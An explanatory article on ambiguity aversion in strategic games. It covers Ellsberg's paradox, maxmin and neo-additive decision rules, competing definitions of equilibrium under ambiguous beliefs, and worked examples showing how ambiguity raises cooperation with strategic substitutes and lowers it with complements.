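# Ambiguity aversion in strategic games and its effect on cooperation

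## Games, ambiguity and what counts as cooperation

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of acting on unknown probabilities. People who have it give extra weight to the worst possible outcome when the odds are unclear, so they turn down options they would accept at known odds. Economists first studied it in individual choices such as bets and investments. From the 1990s, a smaller group of game theorists, including James Dow and Sérgio Werlang, Massimo Marinacci, and Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey, applied it to games, where the unclear odds concern what other people will do. Their results bear on cooperation because ambiguity aversion brings players closer to the best joint outcome in some games and drives them further from it in others.

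### Strategic games and Nash equilibrium

A strategic game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the result. For example, the fields of two farmers, Ana and Ben, share a blocked drainage ditch. On Saturday each can dig at the ditch or work in their own field. The ditch drains only if both dig. Each cell of the table shows Ana's payoff first, then Ben's.

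| | Ben digs | Ben works in his field |
|---|---|---|
| Ana digs | 10, 10 | 0, 5 |
| Ana works in her field | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. If Ben digs, Ana's best response is to dig, which gives her 10 instead of 5. If Ben stays in his field, her best response is to stay in her own, which gives her 5 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which everyone is playing a best response, so nobody gains by switching alone. Leaving aside equilibria in which the players randomise, this game has two, one in which both dig and one in which neither does.

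De Marco (2016), in *Ambiguous Games without a State Space and Full Rationality*, separates two requirements of this concept, that players choose what they like best given their beliefs about the others and that all of those beliefs are correct. The second is harder to meet. Ana cannot tell from the table which of the two equilibria Ben has in mind. Standard theory lets her assign a probability to his choice. If she puts 0.6 on Ben digging, then digging has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, while her own field gives her 5 for certain, so she digs. At 0.4 she would stay in her field. Her decision therefore depends on a probability that she may have little basis for choosing.

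### Ellsberg's urn

Economists call uncertainty "risk" when the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and "ambiguity" when they are not. Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921, but for some decades it seemed unnecessary. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms behaves as if they assigned a probability to every event, whether or not they had been told the odds. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that reasonable people make but that are inconsistent with any assignment of probabilities.

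His best-known case is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100. Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and most prefer a bet that wins on black or yellow to one that wins on red or yellow. Each choice is sensible by itself, since it picks the bet with known odds (30 in 90, then 60 in 90).

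No single probability distribution is consistent with both preferences. Preferring red to black means that red is more likely than black. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means that P(black) + P(yellow) exceeds P(red) + P(yellow), and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides makes black more likely than red.

Risk aversion cannot reconcile these choices with the standard account. A risk-averse person dislikes spread in the payoffs even at known odds, and would take a sure $50 over a fair coin toss for $100. But all four of Ellsberg's bets pay either $100 or nothing, so even a risk-averse person should choose the bet with the higher probability of $100. People are instead reacting to the missing information about the urn. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2008), in *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, cite experiments showing that a person can be averse to risk and fond of ambiguity,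 or the reverse. Most subjects become more cautious when probabilities are undefined, but a significant minority become bolder, and the same person may be cautious in one situation and bold in another.

Ellsberg did not think such people were simply making a mistake, and some leading theorists' choices supported his view. Moscati (2024), in *Ellsberg 1961*, recounts that Ellsberg put his questions to leading theorists at his seminars and elsewhere. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu chose in line with the axioms, but Savage, who had proposed the axioms, violated them and stuck to his choices.

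Howard Raiffa, who also found himself violating the axioms and felt guilty about it, produced the sharpest counter-argument. Suppose a fair coin decides which bet you get. Under the first plan, heads gives you the bet on red and tails the bet on black or yellow. Under the second, heads gives you the bet on black and tails the bet on red or yellow. Someone with the usual preferences likes the first plan better however the coin lands. Yet each plan wins with probability one half whatever colour is drawn, so they are the same gamble and there seems to be no reason to prefer either. Ellsberg answered that the coin had changed the problem. I give that answer weight because later theory identifies the step in Raiffa's argument that an ambiguity-averse person can reject.

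### Choosing without a single probability

Two decision rules from 1989 allow for the usual choices. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, called maxmin expected utility, a person holds a set of probability distributions instead of one. The person works out each option's expected payoff under every distribution in the set and picks the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest. Suppose a bettor feels sure that the urn holds at least 18 black balls and at least 18 yellow ones, and the $100 prize counts as a payoff of 100. The bet on red is worth 33 under every distribution, while the bet on black could be worth as little as 20. The bet on "black or yellow" is always worth 67, while "red or yellow" could be worth as little as 53. The bettor therefore picks red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", which are the usual choices.

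Maxmin expected utility also answers Raiffa's argument. Raiffa assumes that someone who prefers a bet on red to a bet on black will keep that preference when a coin toss mixes each bet with the same third bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep this principle only when the third bet pays the same whatever happens, because mixing with any other bet can act as a hedge. For example, a coin toss between a bet on black and a bet on yellow has known odds, though neither bet does alone. Under maxmin expected utility, Raiffa's two plans are worth the same, as they should be, and the preference for red over black remains.

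*Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (Schmeidler, 1989) replaces probability with a capacity, which assigns 0 to the impossible event, 1 to the certain event, and never a lower number to an event than to another event it includes. The capacities of two mutually exclusive events need not add up to the capacity of one or the other happening. For the bettor above, black and yellow each have capacity 18/90, but "black or yellow" has capacity 60/90.

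Averaging payoffs with such numbers takes some care. The method, the Choquet integral, ranks the payoffs from best to worst. Each payoff gets as its weight the capacity of receiving at least that much, minus the capacity of receiving strictly more. Consider a ticket that pays 100 on red, 40 on black and 0 on yellow:

- The payoff of 100 has weight 30/90, the capacity of red.
- "Red or black" has capacity 48/90, so the payoff of 40 has weight 48/90 − 30/90 = 18/90.
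- The payoff of 0 takes the remaining 42/90.

The ticket is worth about 41.3 to the bettor, compared with 46.7 to someone who thinks the three colours are equally likely. The difference comes from the extra weight the bettor puts on the worst payoff. Maxmin expected utility over the bettor's set of distributions also gives 41.3, because the two rules agree whenever the capacity is convex. Convexity is how Schmeidler's theory represents pessimism mathematically.

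General capacities are unwieldy. An opponent with ten strategies calls for 9 numbers if beliefs are a probability distribution and for about a thousand if they are a capacity. Chateauneuf, Grant and Eichberger (2003), in *Choice under Uncertainty with the Best and Worst in Mind*, proposed a much simpler kind, the neo-additive capacity, which needs 11. It starts from an ordinary probability estimate and adds two numbers. The degree of ambiguity, δ, measures how little the person trusts the estimate, from 0 (full trust) to 1 (none). The degree of optimism, α, is the share of the distrusted weight that goes to the best outcome; the rest goes to the worst. The value of a strategy is then

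value = (1 − δ) × expected payoff + δα × best payoff + δ(1 − α) × worst payoff.

Ana's digging has an expected payoff of 6, a best payoff of 10 and a worst of 0. With δ = 0.4 and α = 0.25, its value is 0.6 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.6. Her own field still gives her 5 whatever Ben does, so she now stays there, although her estimate of the probability that Ben will dig is still 0.6. She would need an α of at least 0.35 to dig.

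When δ = 0, the formula gives the expected payoff. When α = 0, it is purely pessimistic, a special case of the maxmin rule. When δ = 1, the estimate drops out and only the best and worst payoffs count. Chateauneuf and colleagues write λ for δα and γ for δ(1 − α), and some authors use α for pessimism.

Under this rule, the best and worst payoffs count even when the player's best estimate gives them zero probability. If Ana's best estimate were that Ben will certainly dig, digging would still be worth 7 to her instead of 10. This is why an equilibrium under ambiguity can differ from a Nash equilibrium.

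The other property is a limitation. The neo-additive capacity adds the same amount, δα, to every event that is neither impossible nor certain. In Ellsberg's urn, red can therefore outrank black only if the underlying estimate makes red more likely, and "black or yellow" can outrank "red or yellow" only if the estimate makes black more likely, which is the same contradiction as before. Because a single δ applies distrust evenly to the whole belief, the model suits a player guessing at one opponent's behaviour much better than an urn in which some of the odds are known.

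### Complements, substitutes and externalities

Whether Ana's caution spreads to Ben depends on whether their actions are strategic complements or strategic substitutes. Actions are complements when one player doing more increases the other's benefit from doing more. This is true of two people carrying a sofa, and of Ana and Ben. Actions are substitutes when one player doing more reduces the other's benefit from doing more. For example, once one housemate has scrubbed the kitchen, further scrubbing by the other achieves little.

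*Effect of disclosing the relation between effort and unit reliability on system reliability* (2021) reports a workplace experiment that covers both strategic complements and strategic substitutes. Two workers each maintain one unit of a system. Each has 20 tokens to pay for effort and receives 25 more if the system works. In the series version, the system needs both units, so a worker's extra effort is worth more when the other unit is more reliable. The Nash equilibria are zero effort by both workers or 6 tokens by both. In the parallel version, the system needs only one working unit, so extra effort helps only if the other unit fails. The equilibria are 3 tokens from each worker, or 6 from one and none from the other.

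A player's action has a positive externality if it helps the other player and a negative one if it harms them, whatever the other player then does. A neighbour who clears snow from a shared path creates a positive externality, and one who plays loud music at night creates a negative one. Either kind can occur with substitutes or complements. The housemates' cleaning has a positive externality although their efforts are substitutes. In the standard models that Eichberger and colleagues use, a firm that raises its output harms its rival and makes extra output less worthwhile for the rival, whereas a firm that raises its price helps its rival and makes a higher price more worthwhile for the rival. Peace-making efforts help the other side and are complements.

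The worst case that a pessimist fears depends on the sign of the externality. It is an opponent who does very little if the externality is positive, and one who does a great deal if it is negative.

### Cooperation as an outcome

Here, cooperation means movement from the Nash outcome towards the outcome with the highest joint payoff. Ana and Ben reach their highest total, 20, by digging together, so they cooperate if they move there from the equilibrium in which both stay in their fields. If Ana digs alone, the total drops from 10 to 5, so her effort is not cooperation by this measure, whatever her intentions. One of the Nash equilibria in the ditch game already reaches the highest total, but in many other games, including the prisoner's dilemma, none does.

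The definition is deliberately based on outcomes alone, without regard to motives or agreements, because caution can produce what looks like collusion. Regulators tend to suspect a secret agreement when firms in a concentrated industry hold back output, but Eichberger and colleagues suggest that ambiguity aversion could also explain the low output.

It also leaves out everyone who is not a player. In an earlier version of *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2003) point out that when competing firms cut output, profits rise and consumers lose. Their later paper has a simple model with two firms and a price equal to 1 minus total output. If production costs are zero, each firm produces 1/3 in the Nash equilibrium and the price is 1/3. Joint profit is highest when each produces 1/4 and the price is 1/2. Moving from the equilibrium to this outcome gains the firms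 about 0.028 in total and loses their customers about 0.097, three and a half times as much. If the firms cut output below 1/4 each, their joint profit also falls, so the further cut no longer counts as cooperation even between the two of them.

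## How equilibrium is defined when beliefs about opponents are ambiguous

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's belief about the others is correct. If Ana's belief is a probability distribution, it is correct when it matches the odds of the coin Ben tosses to decide whether to dig. A capacity cannot be correct in that sense because, as Eichberger and colleagues point out, no coin or die has non-additive odds. Theories of games with ambiguity therefore need a weaker condition that still ties beliefs to behaviour.

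Most definitions start from an interpretation of Nash equilibrium as a list of beliefs instead of strategies. In a two-player game, the beliefs are in equilibrium if Ana gives positive probability only to strategies that are best responses for Ben, given his belief about her, and Ben does the same for Ana. Players don't have to randomize. If Ana thinks Ben is equally likely to dig or to stay in his field, she cannot tell which he will choose, and both are equally good for him.

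To extend this to capacities, the theories replace "strategies with positive probability" with the support of the belief, the strategies the player thinks the opponent might play. An equilibrium under ambiguity is a list of beliefs, one for each player, in which every strategy in a support is a best response for the player who would play it. A probability distribution has only one sensible support, but a capacity has several, and the choice among them can change the predictions for the same game.

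### A firm that stays out of a market

Eichberger and colleagues illustrate their own definition with a firm deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. If the firm stays out, it earns 0 and the monopolist (the incumbent) earns M. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it, and each earns d, or start a price war, and each loses L. With M = 6, d = 2 and L = 3, the payoffs, the entrant's first, are (0, 6) if the firm stays out, (2, 2) if the incumbent accommodates it and (−3, −3) if there is a price war.

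| | Incumbent accommodates | Incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant enters | 2, 2 | −3, −3 |
| Entrant stays out | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies (those without randomising). In the first, the firm enters and the incumbent accommodates it. In the second, the firm stays out because it expects a price war. Game theorists usually dismiss the second, since an incumbent facing a new competitor would do better to accommodate it.

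Now suppose both firms have neo-additive beliefs and are pure pessimists (α = 0). The incumbent's best estimate is that the other firm will stay out, but it has some doubt, so its δ is above 0. It values accommodating at (1 − δ) × 6 + δ × 2 and fighting at (1 − δ) × 6 − δ × 3. Accommodating is better by 5δ, so even slight doubt removes the empty threat.

The entrant's best estimate is that the incumbent will certainly accommodate it. Entering is worth (1 − δ) × 2 − δ × 3 = 2 − 5δ, and staying out is worth 0. The entrant therefore stays out if its δ is at least 0.4, or d/(d + L) for a gain of d and a loss of L, even though it expects accommodation. This cannot happen in a Nash equilibrium, where an entrant that expected accommodation would enter and earn 2.

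The threshold also makes entry depend on the size of the loss from a price war. If that loss rises from 3 to 8, a δ of 0.2 is enough to keep the entrant out. In the Nash equilibrium with entry, the loss makes no difference. Eichberger and colleagues find it plausible that the entrant would stay out, because a firm usually knows much less about an industry it has not yet joined, though they suspect that its confidence would grow if it saw the incumbent accommodate other entrants.

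One kind of Nash equilibrium is similar. If the incumbent is certain that nobody will enter, fighting and accommodating give it the same payoff, so it may randomise between them. The entrant stays out if the probability of a fight is at least 0.4. This threshold is the same as before because a pure pessimist with δ = 0.4 gives the price war the same weight as an expected-utility maximiser who assigns it a probability of 0.4. The two accounts differ only in what the incumbent would do if the entrant entered.

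### All the priors or any of them

The cautious outcome requires the price war to affect the entrant's decision even though it is outside the support of the entrant's belief. With δ = 0.5, accommodation has a capacity of 0.5, the price war has a capacity of 0, and the two together have a capacity of 1. *Nash Equilibrium Under Knightian Uncertainty* (Dow and Werlang, 1994) defines the support as a smallest set of strategies such that everything outside it has capacity 0. Here that set contains only accommodation, which is a best response for the incumbent, so the beliefs are in equilibrium.

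Lo (1996), *Equilibrium in Beliefs under Uncertainty*, in effect defines the support as the smallest set with capacity 1. This set contains both accommodation and the price war, so the price war would also have to be a best response, which it is not if the incumbent has any doubt about the entrant. For an ordinary probability distribution, the two supports are the same because a set has probability 1 exactly when everything outside it has probability 0.

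Sets of priors make the contrast clearer. Lo's players hold a set of probability distributions about each opponent, as do those in Klibanoff (1996), *Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games*. Bade (2007), in *Ambiguous Act Equilibria*, restates four definitions in these terms for two players who follow the maxmin rule. All four require the opponent's actual strategy, which may be a randomised one, to be among the distributions in the player's set. Klibanoff asks for nothing more. The others add a condition:

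- Dow and Werlang: no distribution in the set is confined to just some of the strategies that the opponent actually uses.
- Marinacci: every distribution in the set gives positive probability to every strategy that the opponent actually uses.
- Lo: any strategy that has positive probability under some distribution in the set is a best response for the opponent.

Lo's condition restricts which of the opponent's strategies a player may consider possible, while the others require only that the player's beliefs include the strategy the opponent actually plays.

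Dow and Werlang's support always exists but may not be unique. Marinacci's support is the set of strategies that individually have positive capacity, so it is unique but can be empty. Both problems occur under complete ignorance, when every event that is not certain has capacity 0. Any single strategy is then a support in Dow and Werlang's sense, and Marinacci's support is empty.

Eichberger and Kelsey (2013), in *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*, show that these definitions of support differ less than they seem to when the capacity is convex. They propose defining the support as the set of strategies that have positive probability under every prior. This always equals Marinacci's support, and it equals Dow and Werlang's whenever theirs is unique. The important disagreement is therefore whether the support should contain only the strategies that are possible under every prior or, as Lo has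 it, all those that are possible under at least one.

In a first version of their paper, Dow and Werlang (1992) considered more than one definition of equilibrium. For one of these definitions, they reported their most striking results, including the breakdown of backward induction in a twice-repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Why Lo's definition leads back to Nash

Lo showed that his equilibria generically coincide with Nash equilibria, except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs. The reason is easiest to see with two players who can randomise. By the minimax theorem, a maxmin player's choice is also an ordinary best response to one distribution in the player's set, the least favourable one. Lo's condition makes every strategy in that distribution a best response for the opponent. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the two least favourable distributions together form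 a Nash equilibrium.

The remaining difference comes from ties between strategies. As Bade notes, a player in Lo's equilibrium may use a strategy that is never better than another and sometimes worse, because the player considers only the least favourable distribution, under which the two may be equally good.

Eichberger and colleagues grant that Lo's support has the advantage of including every strategy that influences the player's choice. They reject it because it rules out what they want to study, which is doubt about whether the opponent will play a best response. Lo's players are unsure only about which best response the opponent will choose. Such a theory can hardly explain departures from Nash equilibrium, although Eichberger and colleagues add that explaining them was not Lo's aim.

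In Lo (1995), *Nash Equilibrium without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, a player does not know that the opponent is rational but considers rationality infinitely more likely than irrationality. Under suitable preferences, this belief is enough to produce cautious play.

### Fear of a move the opponent would never make

A strategy is rationalizable if a player could choose it while believing that the opponent is rational, that the opponent believes the same of the player, and so on without end. A maximin strategy has the highest possible worst-case payoff. Dow and Werlang proved that their equilibrium exists for any degree of uncertainty aversion, and that players in it may choose maximin strategies that are not rationalizable. Bade discusses a game of Klibanoff's that shows how this can happen.

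| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 0, 4 | 0, −100 |

The row player does better with Top whatever the column player does. If the column player is sure that the row player recognizes this, the column player chooses Right and gets a payoff of 2. (Top, Right) is the only Nash equilibrium, and Left is not rationalizable. But the column player would lose 100 by choosing Right if the row player chose Bottom, while Left always yields at least 0.

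Suppose the column player is a pure pessimist whose best estimate is that the row player will certainly choose Top. Left is worth 0 and Right is worth (1 − δ) × 2 − δ × 100 = 2 − 102δ, so the column player prefers Left when δ exceeds 1/51, or about 0.02. Top and Left are then an equilibrium under the definitions of Klibanoff, of Dow and Werlang, and of Marinacci, but not under Lo's, because Bottom is never a best response.

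Many people would choose Left here because, as Eichberger and Kelsey argue, the player may doubt that the opponent is rational or may doubt having understood the game correctly. However, an expected-utility maximiser with ordinary probabilities could have the same doubts, and would also prefer Left if she thought the row player had a 2% chance of choosing Bottom by mistake.

Bade generalises this point into a criticism. She proves that every two-player equilibrium in Klibanoff's sense, and therefore every one in Dow and Werlang's or Marinacci's, corresponds to an equilibrium between expected-utility maximisers who disagree about what might happen. In this game, the column player thinks that Bottom is possible and the row player is sure that it will not occur. According to Bade, this disagreement does more than ambiguity aversion to move the outcome away from Nash equilibrium. She also asks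 what an observer should conclude if the row player chooses Bottom, which only one of the players had ruled out.

Ambiguity aversion restricts which disagreements can matter. If the −100 in the table were 1, an expected-utility maximiser who wrongly gave Bottom a probability of 0.9 would still choose Left, which would be worth 3.6 compared with 1.1 for Right. A maxmin player whose set of priors includes the truth, that the row player is certain to choose Top, would never choose Left, because Left pays nothing against Top and Right pays at least 1 in every case. Pessimism can only make a player give more weight to outcomes that are bad for that player, which is why the theory can predict the direction of change. Bade's theorem still means that someone who sees a player choose Left once in the original game cannot tell ambiguity aversion from an ordinary belief that the opponent might make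 a mistake.

### Fixing the amount of ambiguity in advance

Bade also objects that Klibanoff's and Dow and Werlang's definitions do not restrict how much weight a player puts on strategies that the opponent never uses. The doubts required to explain an outcome may be slight in one case and severe in another. If a theorist can choose their severity afterwards to fit the outcome, the theory can explain too many outcomes.

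In *Ambiguous Games*, Marinacci (2000) adds an ambiguity functional to the usual description of a game by its players, strategies and payoffs. This functional sets how vague the players' beliefs are. Equilibrium then determines which strategies players expect, but the game itself fixes how much they trust that expectation. Marinacci proved a general existence result for equilibria in such games. Bade, who is otherwise critical of this literature, considers Marinacci's approach a controlled way of departing from Nash equilibrium.

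Marinacci applied equilibrium under ambiguous beliefs to a stag hunt. *Beliefs Correspondences and Equilibria in Ambiguous Games* (De Marco and Romaniello, 2011) reworks the example with sets of priors. If two hunters both hunt the stag, each gets 9. If both hunt hares, each gets 7. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the one who hunts hares gets 8. Hunting the stag is worthwhile if the probability that the partner joins is at least 7/8.

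A pessimist hunts hares if their priors include probabilities below 7/8 that the other hunter will go after the stag, and an optimist hunts the stag if their priors include probabilities above 7/8. When ambiguity is high enough, the only equilibrium is therefore hunting hares for pessimists and hunting the stag for optimists. A promise to hunt the stag does little to reassure a pessimist. Robert Aumann observed that each hunter wants the other to go after the stag, so both would make the promise whatever they intended to do.

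De Marco and Romaniello object that a fixed set of priors cannot represent beliefs that depend on the player's own choice. A hunter, for example, may think there is a small chance that the partner will see the choice and respond to it. That makes hunting the stag more attractive, so optimists need less ambiguity to choose it and pessimists need more to give it up.

*Non-Additive Beliefs and Strategic Equilibria* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 2000) also made the degree of ambiguity a parameter, and extended Dow and Werlang's definition to games with more than two players. In most applications, Eichberger and colleagues use a version with two players and neo-additive beliefs. Each player has a probability estimate π over the opponent's strategies, a δ and an α, and values strategies by the neo-additive formula. The support of a player's belief is the set of strategies that have positive probability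 under π. The beliefs are an equilibrium under ambiguity if every strategy in the support of each player's belief has the highest possible value for the opponent. The modeller chooses δ and α, and the equilibrium condition determines π. If δ = 0 for both players, the equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

The support depends on π alone because the older definitions do not work well when players are optimistic. If δ and α are both positive, every strategy has a capacity of at least δα, even one the player is almost sure the opponent will not use. Marinacci's support would then contain every strategy. Eichberger and Kelsey argue that this would confuse players' beliefs with their attitudes to uncertainty.

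### Finding an equilibrium and proving that one exists

The neo-additive version is easy to solve. Replace each payoff u(s, t), where s is the player's own strategy and t the opponent's, with

(1 − δ) × u(s, t) + δα × M(s) + δ(1 − α) × m(s).

Here M(s) is the best payoff that s could bring and m(s) the worst. Any Nash equilibrium of this transformed game in pure strategies is an equilibrium under ambiguity of the original game, in which each player's estimate puts all its probability on what the opponent plays. For the entry game with δ = 0.5 and α = 0 for both firms, the transformed payoffs are these:

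| | Incumbent accommodates | Incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant enters | −0.5, 2 | −3, −3 |
| Entrant stays out | 0, 4 | 0, 1.5 |

Staying out is now better for the entrant whatever the incumbent does, and accommodating is always better for the incumbent, so the cautious outcome is the only Nash equilibrium of the transformed game.

This method can also be used to prove that an equilibrium exists. Suppose that each player chooses a number from a closed interval, such as a price or a quantity, and that the game has positive or negative externalities throughout. Suppose also that payoffs are continuous and are concave in the player's own choice (each further increase in the choice adds less to the payoff, or reduces it more, than the one before). The opponent's worst choice for the player is then always at the same end of the interval, and the best choice at the other. The transformed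 payoff is an average of three concave functions, so it is also concave, and the standard theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

Without such externalities, optimism can destroy concavity, because M(s) takes the best case separately for each s, and the highest of several concave functions need not be concave. Eichberger and Kelsey therefore use lattice theory, which does not require concavity. Their proof covers players with any mixture of optimism and pessimism, but only in games with positive externalities and strategic complements.

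### Coins, urns and basil plants

Nash's existence theorem relies on mixed strategies, in which players randomise with known odds. Under ambiguity, the value of a coin toss is unclear. Suppose you win 1 if your choice of heads or tails matches your opponent's and lose 1 if it does not. If you are a pure pessimist and know nothing about your opponent, heads and tails are each worth −1 to you.

If you toss a coin to choose between heads and tails, your expected payoff before it lands is 0 whatever the opponent does. Valuing the toss at 0 treats it as a hedge, as in Raiffa's argument against Ellsberg. Once the coin has landed, you hold either heads or tails, and each is still worth −1. Eichberger and Kelsey regard the right treatment of mixed strategies as an open question. In their own equilibrium, players choose pure strategies, and a support with several strategies means only that others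 cannot tell which one a player will choose.

Bade and, independently, Riedel and Sass (2014), in *Ellsberg Games*, instead let players randomise with ambiguous devices. One of Bade's examples is a professor who will set an exam on topic A only if her basil plant grows more than 300 leaves by the end of term. Students who know nothing about basil can know her strategy exactly and still be unable to put a probability on topic A. Riedel and Sass use urns like Ellsberg's, whose contents the players only partly know. With such devices, every player can still know the others' strategies, as Nash originally required, because the ambiguity lies in the strategies themselves.

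Bade proves that in two-player games, any actions ambiguity-averse players might take in an equilibrium with ambiguity could also occur in an ordinary mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, so an observer could not tell the two apart. Her proof assumes that players never use a strategy when another is at least as good in every case and better in some, and that they find their own actions as ambiguous as their opponents do. Eichberger and Kelsey point out that her result does not apply to their equilibrium, in which players find their opponents' actions ambiguous but not their own.

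With three players, an ambiguous device can change the outcome. Bade's example, which she adapted from Aumann, can be told as a story about two firms that have a deal and an inspector who can visit only one of them. If both firms keep the deal, all three players get 3. If both break it, all three get 1. If only one breaks it, that firm gets 8 if the inspector visits the other firm and 0 if not, and the other two players get 0.

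When both firms keep the deal, the inspector gets 3 whichever firm it visits, so it is willing to choose at random. But no known odds can make both firms keep the deal. With a fair coin, a firm that breaks the deal expects 4, which is more than 3, and tilting the odds to deter one firm gives the other more reason to break it. Suppose instead that the inspector draws from an urn, and that both firms know only that the probability of a visit to either of them lies between 1/4 and 3/4. A pessimistic firm fears that its own chance of a visit is 3/4, so it values breaking the deal at 1/4 × 8 = 2 and keeps the deal. Both firms can fear the worst at once because their worst cases are different distributions. The total payoff is then 9, compared with 3 in the Nash equilibrium in which both firms break the deal.

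### Moving a set of priors

Sets of priors can describe many more kinds of doubt than a single δ, but they are harder to use in a theory of equilibrium because the modeller has to specify how ambiguous a belief is before knowing which strategy the player will expect. This is simple in the neo-additive version, where δ stays fixed while π changes. Hartmann and Kelsey (2024), in *Location Invariance and Games with Ambiguity*, propose a way to keep ambiguity fixed as the expected strategy changes for a set of any shape.

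Hartmann and Kelsey start from an urn that holds 100 white and black balls. In one case, you know that at least 20 are white and at least 40 are black, so the probability of drawing white lies between 0.2 and 0.6. In another, you know that at least 10 are white and at least 50 are black, so the probability lies between 0.1 and 0.5. White is less likely in the second case, but there are 40 balls of unknown colour in both, so they conclude that the ambiguity is the same. In general, they say that two sets of priors have the same ambiguity if one can be shifted onto the other without changing its size or shape, a property they call location invariance. For neo-additive beliefs, having the same ambiguity means having the same δ.

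In the entry game, suppose that the entrant's probabilities for a price war always form a range of width 0.4. The range runs from 0 to 0.4 if the entrant expects accommodation, and from 0.6 to 1 if it expects a fight. Every other possible range is a mixture of these two. For example, the range from 0.3 to 0.7 is halfway between them. A single number between 0 and 1 is therefore enough to specify the belief, just as it is for an ordinary mixed strategy over two actions.

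The same correspondence holds for any finite number of strategies, and it lets Hartmann and Kelsey prove that an equilibrium exists by using a fixed-point theorem, as Nash did. Their players choose pure strategies, so the proof needs no assumption about how players value randomizing. The result holds for every game with finitely many players and strategies, and for every mixture of optimism and pessimism. It doesn't require concave payoffs or strategic complements. When each set of priors contains only one distribution, the result reduces to Nash's theorem.

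At least one strategy must have positive probability under every distribution in the set. This excludes complete ignorance, where the range of probabilities already runs from 0 to 1 and cannot widen. In games with more than two players, any two players are also assumed to hold the same beliefs about a third and to think that their opponents act independently. If either assumption fails, the outcome can differ from Nash equilibrium even when nobody faces any ambiguity.

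## Why complements and substitutes give opposite results

An ambiguity-averse player gives extra weight to the most harmful thing the other player could do. Whether she then cooperates more or less depends on her best reply to that action. A housemate who fears that the other will leave the whole kitchen to her scrubs more, because her scrubbing achieves more when the other does none, and the other housemate benefits. Ana, who fears that Ben will stay in his field, digs less because her digging achieves less without his.

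Actions that harm the other player follow the same pattern. A firm that fears that its rival will produce a lot expects a low price, so it produces less, which helps the rival. In a noisy restaurant, where each table has to talk louder to be heard, people who expect the next table to be loud raise their voices, which makes the evening worse for their neighbours. Fear therefore increases cooperation when actions are strategic substitutes, as with cleaning and output, and reduces it when they are strategic complements, as with digging and talking over the noise.

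### The general result

Eichberger and Kelsey (2002), in *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, established this pattern for a broad class of games with pessimistic players. When externalities are positive, more ambiguity lowers the equilibrium action if actions are complements and raises it if they are substitutes. When externalities are negative, both effects reverse, but a higher action is then less cooperative. With either kind of externality, therefore, more ambiguity reduces cooperation if actions are complements and increases it if they are substitutes.

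The paper's abstract has the opposite signs from those given here. It states that, when externalities are positive, ambiguity raises the equilibrium action under complements and lowers it under substitutes. This conflicts with another result in the same abstract, that ambiguity increases donations to a public good, since donations are substitutes with a positive externality. In a 2006 working paper, Eichberger and Kelsey restated the result with the signs given here. One sentence of the working paper has the same error, but the explanation that follows it has the correct signs.

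The 2002 result requires a symmetric game, in which all players have the same strategies and payoff function, and it covers only equilibria in which everyone acts alike. Payoffs must be concave in a player's own action and depend on the others' actions only through a single number, such as the total hours that the rest of a team puts in. Eichberger and Kelsey call this second property aggregate externalities. It gives "the others do less" a clear meaning even when there are many opponents who could each act differently.

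The result is more general in its assumptions about beliefs, since it holds for pessimists with any convex capacity, of which the neo-additive kind with α = 0 is the simplest example. But a pessimist who becomes less sure of the odds also puts more weight on bad outcomes, so the 2002 model cannot separate the amount of ambiguity from the player's attitude to it. The later papers separate the two.

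### Four cases in numbers

A small example shows all four combinations. Two players each choose an action between 0 and 3. If a player chooses s and the other chooses t, the player's payoff is

s(1 + b·t) − s²/2 + k·t.

The players' actions are complements if b is positive and substitutes if b is negative. The number k adds a direct benefit or harm from the other player's action. In the cases below, k is large enough in magnitude to determine the sign of the externality, which is positive when k = 2 and negative when k = −2.

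As a player raises s, her payoff changes at a rate of 1 + b·t − s, so her best response is s = 1 + b·t. A pure pessimist replaces t with a weighted average of the action she expects and the most harmful one, (1 − δ)t + δw, where w is 0 if the externality is positive and 3 if it is negative. With b = 0.5, k = 2 and δ = 0.5, w is 0 and the best response is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5t = 1 + 0.25t. Both players choose the same action in equilibrium, so s = 1/0.75, or about 1.33. Without ambiguity, it would be 1/0.5 = 2.

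| | Action at δ = 0 | Action at δ = 0.5 | Joint payoff at δ = 0 | Joint payoff at δ = 0.5 | Highest possible joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements, positive externality (b = 0.5, k = 2) | 2 | 1.33 | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Substitutes, positive externality (b = −0.5, k = 2) | 0.67 | 0.80 | 3.11 | 3.52 | 4.5 |
| Complements, negative externality (b = 0.5, k = −2) | 2 | 2.33 | −4 | −4.67 | 0 |
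| Substitutes, negative externality (b = −0.5, k = −2) | 0.67 | 0.20 | −2.22 | −0.48 | 0 |

The pessimist's action rises in two cases and falls in two, but the joint payoff rises in both cases with substitutes and falls in both with complements. The sign of the externality determines both which action the pessimist fears and whether a higher action by the pessimist helps or hurts the other player. Changing that sign reverses both, so the effect on cooperation stays in the same direction. Changing the sign of b reverses only the pessimist's reply, so the effect on cooperation reverses too.

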